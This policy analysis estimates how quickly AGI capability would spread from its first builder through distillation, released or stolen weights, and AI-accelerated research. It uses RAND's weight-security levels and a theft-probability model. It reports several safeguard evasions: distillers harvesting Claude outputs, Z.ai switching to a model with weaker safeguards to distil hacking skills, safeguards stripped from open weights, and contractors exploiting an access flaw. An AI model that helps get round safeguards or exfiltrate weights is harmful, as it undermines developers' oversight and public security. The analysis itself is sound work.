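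China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". None of the three companies accused in February had responded by the time TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba did not respond to a Chinese state newspaper in June. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told the newspaper that the whole industry distils models and that the charge was meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Some Western critics found the complaint hypocritical because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without permission, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. These objections are about whether distillation is wrong and have little bearing on how much it helps.

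Lambert argues that a follower can't get the full ability to reason across many kinds of task from a teacher model's answers, because models usually learn it through their own trial and error in large-scale reinforcement learning.

### What governments and companies have done

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo on "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026. The government promised to share information with companies, help them develop good defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had been about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist,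 but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

Uren expects the grey market for Claude in China to outlast any restriction short of cutting off everybody. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there, but resellers do, at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Students, professors and programmers buy most of this access, and some resellers also record their customers' conversations and sell the records to model developers.

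Anthropic looks for patterns typical of distillation, requires proof of identity when it suspects resale, bans accounts linked to a campaign, and shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that, in early results, distillers had 90% to 99% less data to harvest and its classifiers wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

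A cut of that size may still leave a follower with enough data. If Alibaba really collected 1.5 trillion tokens in three months, 1% of that is 15 billion, more than three times the size of the set DeepSeek used to teach the small Qwen models to reason. But that set consisted largely of full reasoning, the part of a model's output that Anthropic now protects most, and it covered little besides mathematics and code. The measures probably slow a follower that wants a broadly capable agent more than one that wants a single skill.

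### Where distillation stops

A follower can only distil a model it can access. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use.

Distillation also leaves a follower with much of the work still to do. DeepSeek's student models were built on existing base models, and a follower that wants better results than theirs still needs reinforcement learning, which requires tasks, graders and chips. The teacher model can write tasks and grade answers, but the follower still has to obtain the chips.

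Smaller students also have a narrower range of skills. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of skills. He adds that distilled models may do best on the benchmarks their developers had in mind. The White House memo similarly warns of products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks", in ASIS International's words.

Imitation alone doesn't take a student past its teacher. None of the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 beat it on any of the four tests. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going further may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower could still overtake its teachers by adding its own training to what it copied, or by learning from several with different strengths, but the gain beyond them would then come from its own work.

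### Telling distilled progress from independent progress

To judge whether a follower could keep up without the leaders' models, an analyst has to separate the two kinds of progress. The cleanest way is to train the same base model with and without a teacher, as in the 32-billion-weight comparison. Even then, the base model could have picked up traces of a teacher from the web. To address this, DeepSeek's researchers repeated their reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. This shows that some reasoning ability can develop without a reasoning model to copy, but a model of the same size that learned from R1's answers scored 55.5%.

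Outsiders can't usually run such experiments and have to rely on weaker signs.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A follower that improves soon after each of a leader's releases, on the same skills that improved in that release, is probably learning from the leader's models. But it may have copied a published idea instead, which would produce the same timing.

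Researchers have compared which words and phrases different models overuse, and some concluded that DeepSeek had switched from learning from OpenAI's models to learning from Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data. A model can also pick up another's style by accident, as DeepSeek's V3 may have done from the OpenAI answers in its web data. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such answers in the final phase of pretraining.

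**Scores above every available teacher.** If a follower beats every model on sale when it was training, copying can't explain the whole score.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service could have been measuring Claude, which would make Moonshot's lag look far too short. This is another reason to prefer results from testers who ran the weights themselves.

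Companies that refrain from distilling could serve as a comparison group. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. It isn't among the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September. Ho guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for the compute that went into it, as one would expect of a company that doesn't distill. But this is a guess about one company, and ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways.

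### What withholding a model does to the lag

If a leader does not release its best model, followers cannot use it as a teacher for distillation. How much this delays a follower depends on how long it would have had to wait for compute anyway, because it needs the teacher's answers mainly in post-training, near the end of development. Until it has enough compute to pretrain a suitable base model, the lack of a teacher does not delay it.

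Take the two followers from the earlier example, with the compute needed falling 6× a year and a teacher cutting it threefold. The leader's holding time starts when it first has the model. Leaving out the time for the training run itself, the waits are:

| The leader holds the model for | Large follower (tenfold gap) | Small group (thousandfold gap) |
|---|---|---|
| No time | 8 months | 39 months |
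| 6 months | 8 months | 39 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| Ever | 15 months | 46 months |

Withholding a model for six months delays neither follower. After eight months, each additional month delays the large follower by a month, until at 15 months it no longer needs a teacher. The small group would be delayed only if the leader withheld the model for more than three years. If s were 6, withholding the model permanently would delay each follower by a year.

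The calculation assumes that the withheld model is the only useful teacher, but Mythos Preview shows how that assumption can fail. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it judged weaker, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers. GLM-5.3, which also had strong hacking abilities, came out 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On short hacking tasks, Z.ai's previous model had lagged Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, by almost exactly as long.

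GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview, so withholding Mythos Preview may have held Z.ai back in a way these dates don't show. But withholding a model does little to slow followers when a competitor sells one nearly as good. It works better for a leader well ahead of everyone else, because a follower that distils the next-best model gets only as far as that model.

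## Accounting for released and stolen weights

A follower that learns from papers, new staff or a rival model's answers still has to train its own model, but one that obtains the weights of a finished model gets the whole capability in the time it takes to copy the files. The developer can't get the weights back. UK AISI points out that after a release, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model.

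Anyone can get released weights, so in an estimate a release ends the lag for every actor that can afford to run the model. A thief gets one copy and usually has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the estimate includes theft as a risk that the lag ends early for one actor.

### What the weights give their holder

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect weights from theft. Unlike training a model, running one takes only chips, the model's weights and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

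Holders can also remove the safeguards, and some models have few to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially harmful hacking and biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. Closed models' safeguards fail too. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair their models, and nobody can repair the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

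In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model with released weights, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers publish the code of such fixes before users receive the update. The developer of a closed model could have blocked the work on these attacks or closed the user's account.

Defenders benefit from the same freedom. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines and rely on a model that no supplier can change or withdraw. Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because criminals can change their tactics in a week and hospitals cannot adapt that quickly.

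Holding the weights doesn't make someone a builder, however. Developers rarely publish their training data and code, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, note. What a holder still needs depends on the goal:

| Goal | What the weights provide | What the holder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Everything it learned in training | Chips and software to run it |
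| Adapt it to a task | A starting point | Examples and a modest amount of compute |
| Train a smaller model on its answers | A teacher that reveals its full probabilities | A base model and some compute |
| Build a much stronger model | A starting point and a teacher | New data, a training recipe, skilled staff and far more compute |

The last row would matter less with AGI, because a model that can do practically any intellectual work could help its holder gather data and reconstruct the missing recipe. The holder would then mainly lack chips, which would limit how many copies of the AGI could work on the problem and how large a model they could train.

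### What it takes to run them

A model's size sets the minimum hardware:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 0.56 bytes each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 49 of them just to hold the model, without room for the data it produces while running. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a model of the same size. Counting only output, a customer would have to generate about 3,600 tokens per second around the clock before renting the chips became cheaper than paying Moonshot.

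Most people who want to use such a model therefore pay a hosting company. Someone who wants to hide their use has to get their own chips, which gives governments and chip sellers some chance of noticing.

Smaller models are much easier to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. According to a copy of the finding on Longterm Wiki, one RTX 5090, at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. These were smaller models, of up to 40 billion weights, that other developers had trained later, not the leaders' own. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

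Small models have kept improving since then. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index two months after GLM-5.2's release. At half a byte per weight, it would take up about 14 gigabytes, less than half of one gaming card's memory. If this pattern held for AGI, any enthusiast could run an AGI-level model about a year after the first one. But a developer would first have to be willing to train the small model and publish its weights.

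UK AISI compared running costs in its hacking tests. It priced each run of up to 100 million tokens on its simulated company network at the developers' advertised rates:

| Comparison | Claude | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One long run | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
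| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on tasks that both could do, though it did worse on the long attack. This comparison uses prices, which may include a profit or fall below the cost of the chips, and the institute ran the open-weight models through other companies. A thief with its own data centre would face different costs.

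Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year. After a year at that rate, a $46 run would cost between $5 and $9. Running costs may delay poorer holders of a large new model for a year or two, but probably not much longer.

### Who releases near-frontier weights, and why

At the end of 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had also published strong models that year. In France, Mistral released its trillion-weight Large 4 in October. In the United States, Amazon released Ergo in early December, and Nvidia and Thinking Machines also publish open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private.

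This group of companies changes often. In July 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, then among the best models in the world, but it kept those of Muse Spark, its strongest model in April 2026, private. The Chinese search company Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba limited the largest model of its 2024 Qwen2.5 family to research, then let anyone use, change and redistribute Qwen3 in 2025.

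Companies have several reasons for giving away an expensive product:

- **Reputation.** Researchers at Chinese companies told outsiders that releases earn them credibility abroad, and benchmark scores help them raise money.
- **Competition.** Once several rivals offer free weights, a company that charges for access to a similar model loses users. This pressure helped change Baidu's policy.
- **Sales of something else.** Nvidia bets that customisable models will increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Moonshot charges for access to its own models and wants an agreement with large resellers.
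- **Politics.** The Chinese government has supported open-weight models, and many countries want AI that a foreign company can't switch off.

In July 2026, Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models. Popularity there doesn't guarantee profit, because the developers charge low prices and customers can run the weights elsewhere.

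Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the supply of open models depends entirely on which business strategies can pay for them. It predicts that Chinese developers will run short of funding first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Moonshot was still releasing weights in November 2026, which is consistent with the forecast, so the prediction can't be tested until 2027.

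Governments could also restrict releases. Interconnects expects a ban by one country to fail because another would train and release a similar model, and it reasons that training a strong model costs little compared with running it for millions of customers. But it applies this argument only to models near the frontier, not at it. For the first year or two after somebody builds AGI, only a few developers might be able to train a similar model, and a few governments could put pressure on all of them. According to The Next Web, as of mid-2026 the White House's voluntary system for reviewing models before release reportedly did not cover open-weight models.

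### How far the open-weight lag depends on a few firms

How far open-weight models lag behind the leader depends on how soon another developer builds the same capability and whether that developer publishes the weights.

time until anyone can hold it = time until a willing developer builds it + that developer's wait before release

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the second term was about twelve days. It could as easily have been a year or indefinite, which would have changed the measured lag without any company getting better or worse at building models.

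On 20 April 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, 153 days behind the leaders on the ECI. Twelve days earlier, Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Spark, but had not published its weights. Muse Spark came out 62 days after the first model at its level. If Meta had published the weights, the open-weight lag on 20 April would have been 74 days, about half as long.

The measured lag grows if companies stop releasing weights. On 3 December, by Raschka's calculation, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, the lag could have been almost twice as long, even though China would still have had the same models.

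Analysts should also calculate the lag without the company that has the best open-weight model. If the two results differ widely, the trend in the lag reflects that company's release policy as much as the spread of capabilities.

For AGI, the first few developers' willingness to publish their weights would matter more than their speed. If the first three kept their weights private and the fourth published, the public would have to wait for the fourth. The companies now leading don't publish the weights of their best models, so a release would probably have to come from a follower.

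### RAND's five security levels

Weights can also spread without their developer's consent. To help companies plan, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the skill and money they could put into an operation, and for each class defined a security level (SL) that should stop it. Each level includes the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections RAND adds |
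|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Ordinary commercial security, limits on who can see sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
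| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage with no connection to outside networks, eight layers |

RAND listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, in nine categories that run from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and physical break-ins. Defending well against one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights to an employee. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

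Limits on outgoing data slow theft because models are large. If a device let only one megabit per second leave the system, a thief would need about 144 days to copy a 1.56-terabyte model. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure was highly effective and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would fail and interfere with legitimate work.

Experts disagreed more about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 protections would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The first version of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

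### Where the leading developers stand in 2026

No leading developer has publicly claimed to meet SL4 or above. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, rates their security as broadly equivalent to SL3. By RAND's definitions, SL3 should stop criminals and disloyal employees but not the more capable state hacking groups.

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two protections that go beyond SL3 or partway to SL4. Only approved programs can run on Anthropic's systems, and network controls limit how much data can leave. Anthropic omits some details from its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes its security level hard for outsiders to check.

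Anthropic also recommends stronger security for the industry than it promises to adopt alone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy keeps its existing protections for all its models but recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, with RAND's SL4 as the reference.

The relevant security level is that of the least secure organisation with a copy of the weights, which may not be the developer. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employers' business and reputation. The same concern applies to any developer that runs its models on another company's machines.

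Attackers are improving too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed attack using it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. If AI gives a criminal gang the skills of a state agency, a company that stays at SL3 becomes less safe each year.

### Recorded leaks and thefts

By 2024, RAND counted one permanent leak of a leading AI model, or arguably two. In March 2023, Meta's first Llama model appeared online after Meta shared it with selected researchers. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that a model with close to GPT-4's performance had leaked. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak is evidence that hackers could break into a leading developer's own storage.

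In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies were using models without permission. The contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic fixed the flaw the day it learned of it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

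Other lapses exposed information about models or software. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of Mythos Preview through a badly configured publishing system, then exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

The best-documented prosecution also concerned know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models, and included chip designs, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In 2023, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed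 to train large models. According to Business Today (2026), prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents indicated plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In September, the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding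 (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Companies also make such complaints against each other. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's engineers to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds data centres. OpenAI denied this. The lawsuit is evidence only of what xAI suspected, and it concerned methods rather than a finished model.

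The public record probably understates theft by states. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a leading model would have good reason to use it in secret, and the developer might not find out for years.

### Adding theft to an estimate

Theft enters an estimate as a yearly probability, q, that a particular actor obtains the weights. If q stays constant, the chance that it succeeds at some point during a lead of T years is:

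chance of theft = 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

The calculation has four steps:

1. Name an actor with both the skill to steal the weights and the chips to run the model.
2. Estimate how long that actor would take to build an equal model without theft. This is T.
3. Choose a low and a high value of q for that actor and its likely target.
4. Report the chance that the lag ends early, along with the original lag.

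Suppose a developer builds AGI, and a rival state would need two years to build its own. Nobody has measured q, so the table below uses two assumed values, 5% and 30% a year. It also assumes that the state can run the model as soon as it has the weights.

| Assumed yearly probability | Theft within one year | Theft within two years | Average time until the state has AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 22.8 months |
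| 30% | 30% | 51% | 17.2 months |

To get the average, the analyst adds up the chance that the state is still waiting at each moment of the two years:

average wait = [1 − (1 − q)ᵀ] ÷ [−ln(1 − q)]

The average lead is a poor figure to report alone. With a 30% annual chance of theft, the average is about 17 months, but the state has a 49% chance of waiting the full two years. If it does steal the weights, it gets them after 10.6 months on average. A government planning for a two-year lead needs to know that it could lose it within a few months.

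The historical record doesn't narrow q, the annual chance of theft per developer, by much. Suppose an analyst found no theft of a leading closed model from three developers over four years, or twelve developer-years. The chance of that record would be 54% if q were 5%, and still 5% if q were 22%. At a q of 30%, it would be 1.4%. Assuming 30% therefore requires a further argument, such as that some thefts stay hidden, or that states would try much harder to steal AGI than today's models.

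q may rise as the lead grows, because a longer lead gives an attacker more time and a stronger motive. It also rises with the number of developers that have AGI. If three developers each had an independent 5% chance a year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft within two years would be 26%. A developer that kept its AGI on an isolated system, with few users and no customers, would be harder to steal from but would earn less from the model. The leader might also use its AGI to find and repair weaknesses in its defences.

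Theft shortens the wait for the thief, but not necessarily for other followers. In the example, a second state or a small group still has to wait until it can build AGI itself, or until the thief or somebody else releases the weights. Applying the theft probability to every follower would greatly overstate how quickly AGI spreads. The estimate should also leave out distillation, which RAND counts as a way of stealing a model, if T already includes it.

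Secrets about methods need a separate entry because they help a follower build a model but don't supply one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five separate levels of protection for them. Weights are a large set of files that a company can lock away, but a useful idea may be in code, documents, messages and dozens of people's heads, and somebody can pass it on in a short conversation. The paper mainly recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The higher levels involve isolated buildings and limits on travel and remote work, which many researchers would dislike.

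A stolen method saves at most the time the follower would have spent working it out, plus any saving in compute. If the compute needed for AGI falls 10× a year anyway, a method that cuts it threefold would let the follower afford the training run about six months sooner, by the same arithmetic as for distillation. The follower would still have to find the chips, assemble the data and complete the run.

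## Estimating how long AGI would stay with its first builder

AGI would stay with its first builder only until it reached someone else through the fastest available channel. To estimate that time for a particular follower, an analyst works out how long each channel (cheaper training, know-how, distillation and weights) would take and uses the shortest time instead of adding them together.

### One procedure for any follower

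1. State the capability as a fixed level, here that of the leader's first AGI, and ignore whatever the leader builds afterwards.
2. Name the follower and estimate its compute gap at the date when the leader builds AGI.
3. Work out how long the follower would take to build an equal model alone.
4. Do the same with a stronger model as its teacher, if anybody sells access to one that good.
5. Estimate when another developer might publish the weights. For a state, add the chance of theft.
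6. Keep the shortest route and compare it with past lags. If the two disagree, widen the range.

Studying the method overlaps with waiting for compute, so in steps 3 and 4:

time to build = the longer of (wait for compute, time to work out the method) + training run

The table applies this to four followers. It assumes that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, that working out the method takes between two weeks and four and a half months, that a training run takes three months, that a teacher cuts the compute needed threefold, and that each follower's own compute stays constant. For example, a mid-sized company with a tenfold gap and a teacher must wait for the compute needed to fall 3.3-fold. At 10× a year this takes 6.3 months, and the training run brings the total to about nine months. At 3× a year the total is 16 months.

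| Follower | Compute gap | Builds without a teacher | Builds with a teacher | Gets released weights | Range to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival leading lab | none | 4–8 months | 4–8 months | 9–28 months | 1–8 months |
| State project that pools a country's chips | 3× | 9–15 months | 4–8 months | 9–28 months | 4–15 months |
| Mid-sized company | 10× | 15–28 months | 9–16 months | – | 6–28 months |
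| Small group | 1,000× | 39–78 months | 33–66 months | 9–28 months | 6–28 months if a company publishes, otherwise 33–78 |

The column for released weights assumes that the mid-sized company publishes its model as soon as it has one.

Past lags lower two of the ranges. Rival labs often match a new capability much sooner than a copier would, because they start work before it is announced. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If each point is worth about half a month, that two-point lead is about one month. Mantell and Stewart report that the longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, which lasted a little over three months.

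Mid-sized companies have also caught up faster than the calculation predicts. GLM-5.2 came out three to eight months after equally capable closed models, although Z.ai had less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute budget. One reason is that a follower's compute grows while it waits. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world's supply of AI chips, the company with a teacher needs 7.5 to 10 months instead of nine to 16. The table therefore uses six months, the central estimate for GLM-5.2, as the low end.

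For the small group, image recognition provides a check from outside language models. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost therefore fell by a factor of at least 3.8 a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. They write that leaders usually have only a short "critical period" before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability. At a rate of 3.8× a year, that period would be 21 months for a group with a tenth of the leader's budget and about five years for a group with a thousandth, so its length depends a great deal on how poor the group is.

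If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta builds AGI first, the other four will probably follow within eight months. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon all released open-weight models in 2026 that trailed the frontier by less than a year. Most of the estimated range for when they would build AGI falls within two years of the first builder, but the slow end falls later. This gives four to nine other builders within two years, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's "5 other actors". A Chinese state project would probably draw on the same companies, so it shouldn't be counted separately, although a state that stole the weights could add one.

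Even on the fastest assumptions in the table, no group with a thousandth of the leader's compute builds AGI within two years. Such groups get it in that time only if one of the other builders publishes the weights, and then thousands could get it at once. The number of "increasingly weak actors" with AGI therefore depends much more on whether five or six companies publish their weights than on how fast training costs fall.

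### When AI speeds up its owner's research

The ranges assume that leaders and followers keep improving at roughly their recent rates. AGI could change that, because it could do AI research and its first builder would have it before anyone else. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought that AI's help with research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

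METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The public version of their findings mainly measures how fast scores have grown on Anthropic's own variant of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

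Outsiders can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If that's right, Anthropic's know-how would help followers a good deal, and keeping it secret slows them down. The public figures also depend on the analysis. Other reasonable choices give a speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The tests cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of them. Progress on messier work may be slower. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, but that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

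The speed-up is easy to miss from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the old pace before and after it. Only the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. An index of public models would therefore be late to show a widening lead.

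Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the methods that make the compute go further. Growth in compute didn't speed up, so the methods must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three.
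2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of the work. Researchers must then be getting four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. By now it may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which fits, though people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. By the same reasoning, if a follower's weaker AI tools made its researchers four times as productive, its methods would improve twice as fast and its models about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. A follower whose AI research tools were several times less useful than the leader's would therefore still get most of the leader's speed-up in AI progress.

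### A model with two speeds

How much a faster leader gains depends on what its followers do in the meantime. Measure capability in months of progress at the old pace. Let L be the follower's starting lag, a and b the paces of the leader and the follower as multiples of the old one, and T the number of months since the leader sped up. For whatever the leader reaches in month T:

lag = (L + a × T) ÷ b − T

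Suppose the follower starts four months behind and the leader doubles its pace. After 12 months the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress, and the follower needs 28 months' worth from its own starting point to match it.

| Follower's pace | What has to be true | Lag for what the leader reaches in month 12 | Backward-looking lag in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Followers get no extra help from AI, and none of the leader's new methods reach them | 16 months | 8 months |
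| Rises by half | Followers have weaker AI tools than the leader, or learn some of its methods | 6.7 months | 5 months |
| Doubles after four months | Followers speed up as soon as their own models are as good as the leader's were when it sped up | 4 months | 4 months |
| Doubles at once | The leader sells its research AI to everybody, or the speed-up has a cause that all developers share | 2 months | 2 months |

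The third case would occur if the speed of research depended only on the quality of a developer's own models. The follower would then go through the same acceleration four months later, so the lag would not change. Faster research lengthens the lead only if something stops the follower from repeating the acceleration, such as too few chips to run as many AI researchers, or methods that the leader keeps secret.

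In the first case, the lag on a public index would be only half the lag to come. The result is also sensitive to the leader's pace. If the follower's pace doesn't change, the 16 months become 8.8 if the leader's pace rises 1.4-fold, METR's figure for all developers, and 28 if it triples. The lag would reach two years only if the leader kept up a doubled pace for 20 months while its followers didn't speed up.

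Recent history fits the lower rows better than the first. By METR's dating, Anthropic had been moving at the faster pace for about a year by autumn 2026. If followers had kept their old speed, the backward-looking lag should have been around eight months. But the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December, and by Mozilla's figures the length of tasks that open-weight models could complete was growing faster than that of closed models, so followers must have sped up too. This comparison covers only released models, so the lead inside the companies could be longer. Speed-ups with other causes have also spread. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability have improved faster than a steady trend from 2023 would predict, seemingly because of reasoning models, which several developers copied within months.

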